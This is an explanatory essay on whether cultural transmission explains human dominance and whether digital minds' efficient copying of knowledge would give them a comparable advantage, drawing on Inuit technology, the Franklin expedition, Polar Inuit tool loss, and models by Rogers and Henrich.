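# Cultural transmission, human dominance and the efficiency of digital minds

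## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Cultural transmission is the passing on of knowledge and skills through social learning, which means learning from what others do, say or make. Many anthropologists think it explains how humans, who began as tropical African primates, came to live almost everywhere on land, because each generation starts from what earlier ones worked out. A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, either an artificial intelligence (AI) system or a computer emulation of a human brain. Its operators can duplicate it exactly, save it and restart it later, and perhaps merge two versions that have learned different things. Some writers infer that digital minds would pass on knowledge far more efficiently than people do, and that this would give them an advantage at least as large as the one culture gave humans.

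In steps, the argument runs:

1. Human dominance came mainly from transmitting knowledge, between people and across generations.
2. Digital minds could transmit knowledge more efficiently than people can.
3. So digital minds would gain an advantage comparable to the human one, or greater.

Step 1 is a historical claim, so its evidence has to come from anthropology and archaeology. The most useful cases are those in which equally intelligent people differ in whether they have inherited the know-how for a place, because they separate the effect of know-how from that of intelligence. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, collected natural experiments of this kind, including cases of explorers who starved where local people flourished. They concluded that superior intelligence alone cannot explain human adaptability and that learning from others must play a crucial role.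 This conclusion is somewhat weaker than step 1, because a cause can be crucial without being the main one. To support the word "mainly" in step 1, we would need to compare learning from others with rival causes such as intelligence, language and cooperation.

Step 2 is a claim about engineering. For AI systems, researchers can measure what a copy costs, how much of what two models learned survives when they are merged, and how much one model learns from training on another's outputs. Nobody has built an emulated brain, so researchers can't measure any of this for emulations, and the support for step 2 in that case is an inference from what software in general allows.

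Step 3 does not follow from the other two without a further premise, that transmission is what limits digital minds. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects this premise, arguing that culture removed a bottleneck peculiar to human evolution. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a discussion among AI safety researchers, includes a related objection that AI systems train in a cultural environment from the beginning, so culture will not bring later systems large gains. Settling the matter would require evidence on whether groups of digital minds learn more, and faster, when sharing gets easier and everything else stays the same.

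The meaning of "comparable" is also unclear, because the two advantages have different baselines. Early humans had an advantage over animals with little or no accumulated culture, whereas digital minds would have one over people, who already have a great deal of it and can read much of what an AI system writes down. A large improvement on human transmission might therefore give digital minds a smaller advantage than early humans gained by improving on almost nothing.

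No single author makes the whole argument. Boyd and his co-authors defend something close to step 1 and do not discuss software. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) works out what saving and copying would do for emulated brains, and Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists copying and the transfer of skills among the ways a digital mind might outdo people. Neither bases the case on the history of human culture. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for step 2 in talks since 2023, including the lecture "Two Paths to Intelligence" on 25 May of that year (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). The abstract of a later talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation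 at acquiring knowledge. Pope combines the two halves of the argument, likening culture to a training method for AI, but does so to reject the inference.

### Learning from others, and building on it

Researchers who study cultural evolution use the word "culture" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, where it suggests opera and novels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023) gives Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's definition as a typical one. They define culture as information that can change how an individual behaves and that the individual got from others of the same species through teaching, imitation or some other kind of social learning. This includes knowing how to make a Cornish pasty and knowing the Cornish language. Other animals have culture in this sense too. The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution?* gives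 the examples of chimpanzees that learn to crack nuts by watching others and whales that learn songs from other whales.

Social learning is usually contrasted with individual learning, in which someone learns by observing the environment or acting on it directly. But the two overlap. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose definitions the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, counts any learning that others influence as social, and others influence nearly all learning. A gardener who finds out alone which bed suits the beans is still growing a plant that earlier farmers domesticated. The distinction is even less clear for AI systems. A language model learns by trial and error, which looks like individual learning, but it trains mostly on text that people wrote.

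A species can build aeroplanes only if its social learning leads to cumulative culture, in which improvements build on earlier ones until the result exceeds what one individual could invent. Researchers often compare this process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that cannot slip back. Many species have traditions, but only humans unambiguously have cumulative culture, according to *Cultural Evolution* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Its example is powered flight, which went from the Wright brothers to the Moon landing in 66 years.

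Populations can still lose useful skills when they become too small or too isolated, or when learners no longer have access to the people who know them, according to the entry on cumulative culture in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The entry also explains that learners must both preserve information and keep good changes in preference to bad ones, for instance by copying whoever appears most successful. This second requirement matters for digital minds.

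### Weights, copies and emulated brains

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network takes in numbers that represent text, images or sound, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs numbers that represent an answer. The arithmetic depends on the network's weights. The *Glossary* of NTIA, a United States government agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to its inputs.

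Training sets the weights. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula (the "loss") measures how wrong the output was. The training program then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The new value of a weight *w* is *w* − *η*·(∂*L*/∂*w*), where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size.

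Suppose a network has a single weight that multiplies its input. If the weight and the input are both 2, the output is 4. If the right answer is 6 and the loss *L* is the squared error, *L* is 4 and its slope with respect to the weight is −8. A step size of 0.05 then moves the weight to 2.4, which raises the output to 4.8, closer to 6. Large models learn the same way, with billions of weights and an enormous number of examples.

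A trained network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, called weights. A computer can save these weights as a file, which allows digital minds to be copied, restored and merged. Copying means duplicating the weights, and optionally the mind's current state (the conversation or task it is in the middle of), so that a second instance runs with the same knowledge. Restoring means starting again from a state saved earlier. Merging means combining what minds have learned from separate training or experience into one mind. When one model can learn only from another's outputs, without access to its weights, developers use distillation, which means training the first model to imitate the second. Distillation resembles human teaching much more than copying does. A brain also stores what it learns in physical changes, but no one can read them out and write them into another brain,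 so, as Hinton points out, the knowledge is lost when the brain dies.

Shulman describes whole brain emulations as software models that reliably mimic the behaviour of human brains. An emulation, or "upload", would start with one particular person's memories and skills. An AI system starts from whatever its developers trained it on, and Sotala notes that it may have little or no resemblance to a human psyche. Both would be files, so copying and restoring should work for both, but altering or combining them may not work equally well. Sotala expects uploads to be harder to modify, since developers can design an AI system to be easy to understand, whereas people may learn to emulate the brain before they fully understand it. Present neural networks are somewhere in between, because engineers can change every weight but understand only part of what the weights do.

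Steps 1 to 3 do not depend on whether digital minds are conscious. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 experts, build consciousness into the term by defining digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Sotala's definition, a mind that runs on a computer, leaves the question open. The argument about transmission needs only this wider definition, because it concerns what such minds could do. Shulman similarly says that emulations could stand in for people in almost any cognitive task, whether or not anyone credits them with mental states. Consciousness does matter a good deal for how people ought to treat digital minds, but Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that it is not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to some degree.

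### Six meanings of "efficient"

Step 2 turns on the word "efficiently", which can mean at least six things.

| Meaning | What one would measure |
|---|---|
| Cost per extra learner | The money, labour and energy it takes for one more individual to have the knowledge |
| Time | The delay between the source knowing something and the learner being able to use it |
| Fidelity | How closely what the learner acquires matches what the source knew or did |
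| Amount sent | How much of everything the source knows reaches the learner |
| Loss at death | How much knowledge disappears when one individual dies |
| Rate of gain | How fast the population's stock of useful knowledge grows |

Human methods already differ on these measures. A printed manual costs little per extra reader, and every copy has the same text, but the reader may need years to become good at the trade. An apprenticeship is slow and expensive, but it teaches things that no manual contains.

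Copying a digital mind could plausibly beat human teaching on all of the first five. An exact copy has everything the original had as soon as the file arrives and a machine is available to run it, and a backup survives the failure of any one computer. Sotala's and Shulman's cases are mostly of this kind. The human advantage, though, came from the sixth. People spread across the world because the stock of useful knowledge grew, not because each of them knew exactly what their parents knew.

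A win on the first five does not guarantee a win on the sixth, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a population loses 10 per cent of its knowledge each generation and discovers 10 new units. Its stock climbs towards 100 units and stops there, because at 100 the losses cancel the discoveries. If transmission became perfect, nothing would be lost and the ceiling would disappear, which is a large gain. But the stock would still grow by only 10 units a generation, and further improvements in copying could raise that figure only if they also raised the rate of discovery. Now suppose a second population still loses 10 per cent each generation but discovers 50 units. If both start from nothing, after ten generations the second population has about 326 units and the perfect copiers have 100, and the perfect copiers do not catch up until the fiftieth generation.

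The calculation understates the effect of transmission because it leaves out how discoveries build on earlier ones. A population that keeps more knowledge should also discover more, and this feedback is the best reason to expect good transmission to speed up growth. How strong the feedback would be among digital minds is an empirical question. If a thousand identical copies all try the same approach to a problem, they achieve no more than one copy would. Some discoveries also depend on experiments or harvests, which faster file transfer does not speed up.

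The value of high fidelity is also ambiguous, since exact copying preserves mistakes as well as insights. The Cultural Evolution Society points out that genes pass between generations with very high fidelity, while people often transform and reconstruct cultural traits as they pass them on. Human culture has accumulated despite these changes, and experiments described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggest that improvement does not always require close imitation, at least for fairly simple tools whose design shows how to make them.

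### Three meanings of "dominance"

Claims about human dominance can refer to geographic range, to numbers or to power over other species.

Boyd and colleagues set out to explain why humans occupy a larger range than any other land vertebrate. By 5,000 years ago, humans lived in virtually every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands in Oceania. Population size is a separate measure, and useful know-how can affect it directly. Boyd and colleagues describe how the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland lost the ability to make kayaks and bows after an epidemic in the 1820s. Their population shrank during the decades without these tools and grew again after Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced them. In *Culture*, Boyd is referring to power when he writes that modern technology lets people dominate the world like no other species.

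The three need not go together. Ants far outnumber people and live on every continent but Antarctica, but they do not control what happens to the forests. Foragers had settled most of the habitable land long before anyone could dam a large river or wipe out a disease.

Range means very little for digital minds, since software can run wherever there is a computer and a power supply. Their numbers would depend mainly on how much hardware they had. The advantage predicted in step 3 is mainly power over other species, including humans. But the best evidence for step 1 is about range, and shows how people with much the same brains managed to live both on the Arctic coast and in the tropics. Even if inherited knowledge allowed foragers to spread across the world, we need a further reason to think it also explains the power of industrial societies, and another to expect the same from software.

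## Could people have spread across the world without inherited knowledge?

According to Boyd and colleagues, people left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago and reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000, and almost the southern tip of South America by 13,000. On the steppe of northern Eurasia, these tropical foragers faced months at −20 °C, few edible plants, and animals that they had never hunted. Local genetic changes seem to have played only a small part in adapting them to such places. The rest was some mixture of working out each habitat on arrival and building on what earlier people had already worked out. The question is how far people could have spread using only what they worked out for themselves.

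People had become versatile before they spread out of Africa. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* (Hallett, Leonardi and Cerasoni, 2025) combined dated archaeological sites from across Africa with models of past climate, and found that from about 70,000 years ago people made increasing use of different habitats, from forests to deserts. Andrea Manica, who worked on the study, told The New York Times (2025) that there was probably no single "magical adaptation", and speculated that populations came into closer contact and exchanged more ideas. That fits an explanation based on inherited knowledge, but the sites show only where people lived, not how they had learned to live there.

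### What it takes to live on King William Island

Boyd and colleagues illustrate their argument with the Netsilik and Copper Inuit of the Canadian Arctic, known together as the Central Inuit. Their way of life was simpler than that of foragers on the coasts of Alaska and Greenland. On King William Island, in Netsilik country, the winter months average between −25 and −35 °C, no trees grow, and there are no plants to gather for most of the year.

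The best winter clothing was made of caribou skin, because its air-filled hairs insulate better than seal or polar bear fur. The animals had to be killed in autumn, when their fur is the right thickness. The makers scraped, moistened and stretched each hide repeatedly until it was pliable, then joined several pieces into a bell-shaped parka that holds heat and lets moisture out when the wearer throws back the hood. They sewed with thread twisted from caribou sinew, using bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. A complicated double stitch kept footwear waterproof, and winter footwear had five layers.

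In winter the Central Inuit lived on the sea ice, in domed snow houses about 3 metres high. A long entrance tunnel below the main room kept heat from escaping. Skins hung inside the walls kept the snow near freezing while the air inside reached 10 to 20 °C. With no wood to burn, people relied on a soapstone lamp that burned seal fat on a moss wick. They used it for heat and light, to cook, and to melt ice for water.

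They had to catch seals for the fat. Seals keep breathing holes open as the ice thickens. A hunter broke the icy cover of a hole with the butt of his harpoon, smelled inside to check whether a seal still used it, and felt the shape of the chamber with a curved antler probe. He then covered most of the hole with snow, tethered a bit of down over the gap, and stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. When he harpooned the seal, the harpoon's head detached and stayed in the animal on a braided sinew line, which he held until the seal tired.

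To hunt caribou, the Inuit needed a bow that could kill at a distance, but they had only driftwood, horn and antler, which are unsuitable for the long, springy bows that people make elsewhere. They made short bows that curved forwards when unstrung, and used a woven web of sinew to strengthen the back, which stretches as the archer draws. Bowyers in central Asia glued the sinew on, but the Inuit lashed it, probably because none of their glues would hold in the cold and damp.

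Hardly any of this equipment is much use without the rest. A hunter can stand still beside a seal hole for hours only in good caribou clothing. Getting the caribou skins depends on the bow, and the bow depends on sinew. The harpoon needs antler for its shaft and sinew for its line. The lamp burns seal fat, and without the lamp a snow house has neither heat nor drinking water. A newcomer who invented an excellent harpoon but not the boots would freeze while waiting to use it. The toolkit is therefore much harder to invent than a list of its parts suggests, because a lone inventor gains little from inventing one part.

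Still, intricacy alone doesn't prove that nobody could work all this out. Boyd and colleagues appeal to intuition when they ask their readers whether they could do it and answer "We don't think so". They support the intuition with two kinds of natural experiment, one in which able people arrive in a habitat without the local knowledge and another in which people who have the knowledge lose it.

### Franklin and Amundsen

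Sir John Franklin left Britain in May 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage, with two ships, 129 men, an extensive library and food for three years. In September 1846 ice trapped the ships off King William Island, and they stayed trapped through the following summer. In April 1848 the 105 men still alive set off on foot, dragging boats on sledges, and all of them died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for centuries, and the name of its main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat". Boyd and colleagues conclude that the sailors were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to use that intelligence, but starved because they lacked local knowledge.

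The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive a dog sled. Everyone in his party survived both winters, and the expedition later made the first successful traverse of the Northwest Passage. Boyd and colleagues say that explorers have been stranded many times, and cite the Burke and Wills expedition into the Australian outback as another example. Stranded explorers who survive often do so because local people take them in.

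The two expeditions differed in more than their willingness to learn, however, and historians have proposed several other causes for Franklin's disaster. A popular explanation was lead poisoning from the solder in the food tins. *A Re-Analysis of the Supposed Role of Lead* (2014) uses the bones of seven men to estimate how exposure varied across the crew, and suggests that some men may have suffered significant harm while others felt little or nothing. Park and Stenton, in *Too far from shore*, rule out lead as a primary cause. They cite studies, including *Franklin expedition lead exposure* by Swanston, Varney and colleagues (2018), that together show that naval sailors elsewhere also had high lead levels and that lead in Franklin's men did not rise during the voyage.

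Scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C, is harder to exclude. *Scurvy as a factor in the loss of the 1845 Franklin expedition* (2012) reports few bone lesions consistent with it, and argues that the navy's usual precautions should have protected the men until they left the ships. But Millar (2023), in *Victorian prescience*, points out that scurvy can kill without marking the skeleton. Taichman, Gross and MacEachern (2017), in *A Critical Assessment of the Oral Condition of the Crew*, proposed tuberculosis. Millar finds this historically plausible but thinks it unlikely that tuberculosis overwhelmed the whole expedition, because tests on some of the remains have found no DNA from the bacterium and the crews had been isolated for more than two years.

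Park and Stenton themselves attribute the expedition's losses to where its ships spent the winter. They compared it with six other naval voyages to the Arctic between 1819 and 1855 that used the same technology. On those voyages an average of 1.67 per cent of the men died each year, close to the 1.38 per cent in the navy as a whole. At those rates, Franklin would have lost five to seven men in three years. The other crews wintered near the shore, where they could hunt and fish, and some brought in thousands of pounds of fresh food. Franklin's ships were at least 20 kilometres from the nearest coast for about 19 months. Surveys of the island's northwest coast have found only one of the expedition's campsites, though regular hunting should have left many.

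Without fresh meat the men probably ran short of thiamine (vitamin B1), which breaks down in stored food. A shortage causes beriberi, which begins with weakness and pain in the legs. Millar calculates that the meat in the navy's short rations, even if fresh, would have supplied about 0.63 milligrams of thiamine a day. British health authorities now recommend 1.0 milligram for men. The timing also fits, since most of the deaths came in the third winter and on the march. In May 1847 the officers left a note reporting "All well", which would be odd if lead or an infection had been weakening the crew from the start.

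This account weakens the argument of Boyd and colleagues in two ways. Six crews with no better grasp of Inuit methods came home with few losses, so a crew with stores and a good harbour could survive without those methods. Boyd and colleagues also overstate the time the men had for invention, which they put at two years. Until the summer of 1847, when the ice failed to break up, the men had food in the hold and good reason to expect that they would sail away. After that, they had less than a year in which they needed a new way to get food, much of it in darkness and with the crew falling ill. Millar adds that the Inuit remembered 1847 as a year without a summer, when game was exceptionally scarce.

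The wintering explanation still supports them on the central point. Park and Stenton think that there would have been ringed seals near the ships, but say that hunting them through their breathing holes was "quite beyond the capabilities of the British sailors". The Central Inuit did this every winter from camps on the sea ice. Being twenty kilometres from land was disastrous for men who could hunt only on land, but would have been much less so for people who knew how to hunt seals. Beriberi and scurvy are therefore weak alternatives to the missing-knowledge explanation, because fresh meat prevents both and the crew did not know how to get it from the seals.

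Crew size is a better alternative explanation. Amundsen had only six companions and one small ship, which he kept in a sheltered harbour on the island. Central Inuit groups were small as well, and perhaps no stretch of ice could have fed 105 extra people, however skilled. The Inuit could not have supported so many either. Taichman and colleagues describe Inuit testimony that several families saw Franklin's men hauling boats along the southwest coast. A few families might teach and feed seven visitors, but hardly a hundred starving ones. Nobody can say whether Franklin's men would have lived if they had mastered Netsilik methods in 1846. But the comparison does show that a large group of capable, well-equipped adults failed to work out, in the time they had, how to live on food that their neighbours had caught for centuries.

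### What the Polar Inuit could not rebuild

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a clearer example, since they were at home in the Arctic and already had most of the skills that Franklin's men lacked. The explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes, who wintered with them in 1853 and 1861 respectively, both reported that they had no kayaks, no bows and arrows and no leisters, the three-pronged spears with which other Inuit caught Arctic char. Their snow houses lacked the long entrance that keeps the heat in. They could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few char although the local streams were full of them.

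The likely cause is the epidemic of the 1820s, which killed many of the older people who knew how to make these things. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so there were no tools left to copy. The Polar Inuit remembered that kayaks, leisters and bows existed and what they were for, but for about 40 years they could not make them. In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools, and the Polar Inuit started using them immediately.

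The Polar Inuit took up the migrants' tools immediately, which counts against the idea that such tools had stopped being worth the trouble, perhaps because the population was smaller or the hunting had changed. The shape of their kayaks also counts against it. Around 1900 these were large and broad like those of Baffin Island, not small and sleek like those of West Greenland. If the Polar Inuit had rebuilt the kayak from memory once they had a reason to, there would be no particular reason for it to resemble the migrants' model. The growth of the population after 1862 is weaker evidence, because the migrants themselves added to the numbers and a population may recover from an epidemic anyway.

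Remembering the tools should have helped the Polar Inuit a great deal. Inventors usually don't know whether a solution exists, but the Inuit knew that one did and roughly what it looked like. They no longer knew which materials to use, in what order, or how to keep the tools from breaking. A small community's failure over four decades doesn't prove that a larger one would also have failed, or that this one would never have succeeded. This is also a single case, and its link to the epidemic is a reconstruction. Still, it comes closer than any explorer story to a change in inherited knowledge alone, with the people, language and place staying the same. Boyd and colleagues report similar losses in Tasmania after its isolation from mainland Australia, and on Pacific islands whose people lost canoes, pottery or the bow.

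### How much faster than genes?

These cases concern small groups over a few years or decades. The evolutionary anthropologist Charles Perreault has tried to measure the effect for the species as a whole. In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026), he estimated how much biological evolution an ordinary group of mammals would have needed to cover as much of the world as humans do.

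ASU News' *How humans took over the planet* sets out the steps. Perreault collected range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal and grouped the species into genera, families and orders. He then modelled how the size of a group's range goes with three stand-ins for evolutionary change:

- the age of the lineage, meaning a group of species with a common ancestor
- the number of species in it
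- the spread of body sizes among them

Older and more varied lineages tend to cover more land. Perreault used this pattern to estimate the age and number of species expected of a lineage with a range as large as that of humans. According to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*, the estimates were 88 million years and some 2,200 species. Humans reached that range as one species in about 300,000 years, so the estimated time is about 293 times as long. Grey wolves, the species with the next largest range, cover half as much land.

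Perreault also compared the ranges of mammal species with the territories of human groups that share a language. Humans live almost everywhere, but each group is specialised for its own environment. Kalahari foragers and Greenland Inuit might not last long in each other's homelands. Among other mammals, such specialisation usually requires populations to separate and stop interbreeding. Perreault writes in the paper that human groups can specialise "without requiring geographic isolation" (quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *How humans’ capacity for cultural adaptation allowed them to spread*, 2026). The Inuit caribou parka fits this account well, since it is a local adaptation that a child from anywhere could grow up learning to make.

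The existence of a large gap is more certain than its exact size, the factor of 293. A lineage's present age can overstate the time it took to spread, because a group may have filled its range early and then stayed there for tens of millions of years. Perreault (2012) found a related problem in an earlier paper, *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, which compared rates of change in human technologies with rates of change in animal bodies. Both look faster when measured over a shorter period. After he corrected for this, culture still changed faster than biology, even allowing for differences in generation time. The same effect could inflate the gap between a 300,000-year human expansion and the spread of much older lineages.

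The factor also depends on when the count starts. It starts with *Homo sapiens*, but our species inherited large brains and toolmaking from earlier members of the genus *Homo*, which is more than two million years old. Counting over two million years would give a factor of 44, which is still large. No plausible starting date makes humans look like a typical mammal.

A more serious limit is that Perreault compares humans with mammals that adapt mainly through their genes, and attributes the difference to culture. Humans also differ from wolves in intellect, language and cooperation, and range maps show only the combined effect of all these differences. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter and took no part in the research, told Scientific American that culture was probably a key to human success, but that the decisive factor could turn out to be cooperation,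 language, individual intellect or some mixture. Perreault's definition of culture makes these factors even harder to separate, because he counts "social norms that sustain large-scale cooperation" as a product of cultural evolution. If people spread because they cooperated, and cooperated because they had learned to, he would attribute the whole effect to culture, and could not tell how much of it came from passing on practical knowledge such as how to build a kayak.

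## How does learning from others build knowledge that no one could invent alone?

Learning from others spares people the effort and risk of finding things out for themselves. If one person tastes an unfamiliar berry, everyone else can learn from the result whether it is safe. But this advantage alone doesn't explain why a species that copies would outdo one that doesn't. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) uses a simple model to show that if copying has no other benefit, copiers multiply until the average individual is no better off than before anyone copied.

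### Why cheap copying is not enough

Rogers imagined an animal, the "snerdwump", that lives in a changing environment. It can behave in two ways, only one of which suits current conditions. The right behaviour adds 10 points of fitness (success in surviving and reproducing) and the wrong one subtracts 10, so a guess averages 0. A snerdwump that works out the right behaviour for itself loses 4 points in doing so, which leaves it with 6. It can instead copy a random member of the previous generation without losing any points. But in each generation there is a 20 per cent chance that conditions are reset at random, which makes old knowledge no better than a guess.

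While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy is an individual learner, whose knowledge is one generation old. It still holds 80 per cent of the time, so copiers average 8 points. They have more offspring than the individual learners, and copying spreads. Copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, and their knowledge gets older. If *p* is the share of copiers and *u* the chance of a reshuffle, a copier averages

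10 × (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

The formula takes the chance that the knowledge is one, two, three or more generations old, multiplies each by the chance that knowledge of that age still holds, and adds up the results. When half the population copies, copiers average 6.7 points. When 90 per cent copy, they average 2.9, well below the individual learners. At 62.5 per cent, copiers and individual learners score the same, so copying stops spreading. Everyone then averages 6 points, as they did when nobody copied.

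Making copying more efficient does not raise the average. If copying used up a tenth of its benefit, the population would settle at 50 per cent copiers, again with an average of 6 points. Removing that loss would raise the share of copiers to 62.5 per cent but leave the average at 6. Boyd and colleagues describe such copiers as free riders, who use information without producing any.

Rogers thought that human culture plainly helps people, so its benefits must come from something his model leaves out. In the model, snerdwumps never improve what they copy, prefer to copy successful individuals, or consider how good their own evidence is.

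### How copying can raise the average

Boyd and colleagues argue that copying raises average fitness only if it helps the population produce useful knowledge as well as spread it. They describe three ways this can happen, each relaxing one of Rogers's assumptions.

People can learn for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy others when it is poor. A hunter may happen to see how the colour and texture of ice relate to its strength on a windy day after a thaw. That hunter learns easily and accurately, while others would struggle to work it out. In the snerdwump example, suppose that learning takes 1 point off an animal's score half the time, when a clear clue turns up, and 7 points otherwise. The average loss is still 4 points, so animals that always learn for themselves still average 6. Animals that copy whenever they lack a clear clue, and otherwise learn for themselves, get 9 points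 half the time and about 6.7 the other half, for an average of about 7.8. This strategy is stable because copying yields more than the 3 points left after learning without a clear clue, but less than the 9 left after learning with one.

Copying also lets small improvements accumulate. Bows vary in length, width, cross-section, taper and curvature. A small random change to a reasonably good bow improves it about half the time, whereas a large change helps only if it is in nearly the right direction. An archer who could not copy would have to start from an instinctive design, and any improvements would be lost when the archer died. Someone who copies an improved bow can put the same effort into improving it further. Mesoudi (2017), in *Pursuing Darwin's curious parallel*, a review of research on cultural evolution, treats this as the main answer to Rogers, arguing that social learning raises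 a population's fitness when people can learn from others what they could not have learned alone.

Finally, learners can copy whoever is most successful, even if they don't know what the success depends on. Boyd and colleagues imagine someone whose uncle has a bow that shoots farther. The uncle's bow is thicker and less tapered, and he attaches the sinew with a different plait. The learner copies all three features, though only the plait made the difference. Someone else might combine the best local bowyer's design with the plait used by the best hunter in the next community and end up with a better bow than either without inventing anything.

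The kayak keel of West Greenland shows how copying successful people and improving on what they do can work together. When firearms arrived, Inuit hunters could not use them from kayaks, because the boat veered off course as soon as they put down the paddle to aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships. It was noisy, and the fastenings tended to break. Younger hunters copied him anyway, perhaps because of his reputation. Embarrassed by their crude versions, they hid them below the waterline and found by accident that this position let them shoot from the kayak. Further small changes over the next 50 years produced the modern keel.

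Experiments with puzzle boxes suggest that people readily copy what they do not understand. Children who watch an adult open such a box repeat even the steps that look unnecessary, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. In Fiji, food taboos keep pregnant women from eating several kinds of toxic fish, though the women give different reasons for the taboos they share. Copying without understanding can also spread useless practices, and harmful ones if the harm is not obvious. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, copying successful people can improve a technology even when nobody knows why it works, but experiments have not ruled out a role for causal reasoning.

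### How many learners a skill needs

Copying the most skilled person works only if some learners match or surpass that person. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses a model to work out how many learners this takes. The model gives each person a score for skill at a task, such as making nets. In each generation, *N* learners all try to copy the best performer from the previous generation.

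Most learners end up less skilled than the person they copy. Henrich assumes that their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The most common result is *α* below the skill of the person they copied, and *β* measures how widely the results spread. A skill that is hard to learn has a large *α*. Making a bone-tipped arrow in Tierra del Fuego, for instance, took 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood, and small errors ruined the arrow.

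The change in average skill follows in three steps.

1. The average of a Gumbel distribution lies *εβ* above its most common value, where *ε* is about 0.577. The average learner therefore ends up at the best performer's skill, minus *α*, plus *εβ*.
2. The best performer's lead over the average depends on *N*. If *m* is the most common result, the chance that one learner scores below *x* is exp(−e^(−(*x* − *m*)/*β*)). The chance that all *N* do is this expression raised to the power *N*, which gives the same curve moved up by *β* ln *N*. So the best of *N* learners is, on average, *β* ln *N* above the mean.
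3. Adding the lead gained by copying the best to the loss in copying gives the change in average skill per generation:

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*).

The skill improves if this is positive and decays if it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the threshold, *N** = e^(*α*/*β* − *ε*). The table shows the threshold for four skills and how fast each would change in a large and a small population.

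| Difficulty, *α*/*β* | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners (in units of *β*) | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 83 | +3.87 | +2.26 |
| 7 | about 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 | about 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed to maintain a skill by about 2.7. If a population shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, it keeps improving at skills of difficulty 5 and 7 but starts to lose the one of difficulty 8. Individuals may occasionally reinvent the lost skill, but too few learners copy it well for it to last.

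Variation among learners helps in this model because improvements come only from the rare copy that is better than the original, even though most copying errors are harmful. With perfect copying, *α* and *β* would both be zero, so nothing would be lost or improved.

*N* also has to be the effective number of learners, meaning the number of independent attempts they make after discounting overlap. Ten learners who always make the same mistakes, as identical copies of a digital mind might, give the population only one chance of a better result. Contact between groups raises the effective number. As Henrich points out, a small band that often meets its neighbours belongs to a much larger pool of learners.

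### Did Tasmania lose its tools because it was cut off?

Henrich built the model to explain a puzzle about Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas turned it into an island between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanish from the record about 3,500 years ago. Over the same period, stone tools became somewhat finer.

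The model can account for both trends because isolation would hurt only the skills hardest to copy. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He leaves out children and older people, allows for men and women doing different work, and arrives at about 800 learners for any one skill.

Henrich disputes other researchers' proposal that Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth making in their climate. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is farther from the equator than Tasmania and has similar cold winds, yet its foragers hunted with bows, fished with nets and barbed spears, and wore sewn capes and moccasins. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, had food-getting tools as simple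 as the Tasmanians', despite a tropical climate.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute any general decline. They say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Many of the other missing tools may never have existed there, which Henrich also allows. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something abrasive. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. If bone points were the only loss, Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, the opposite of what the model predicts.

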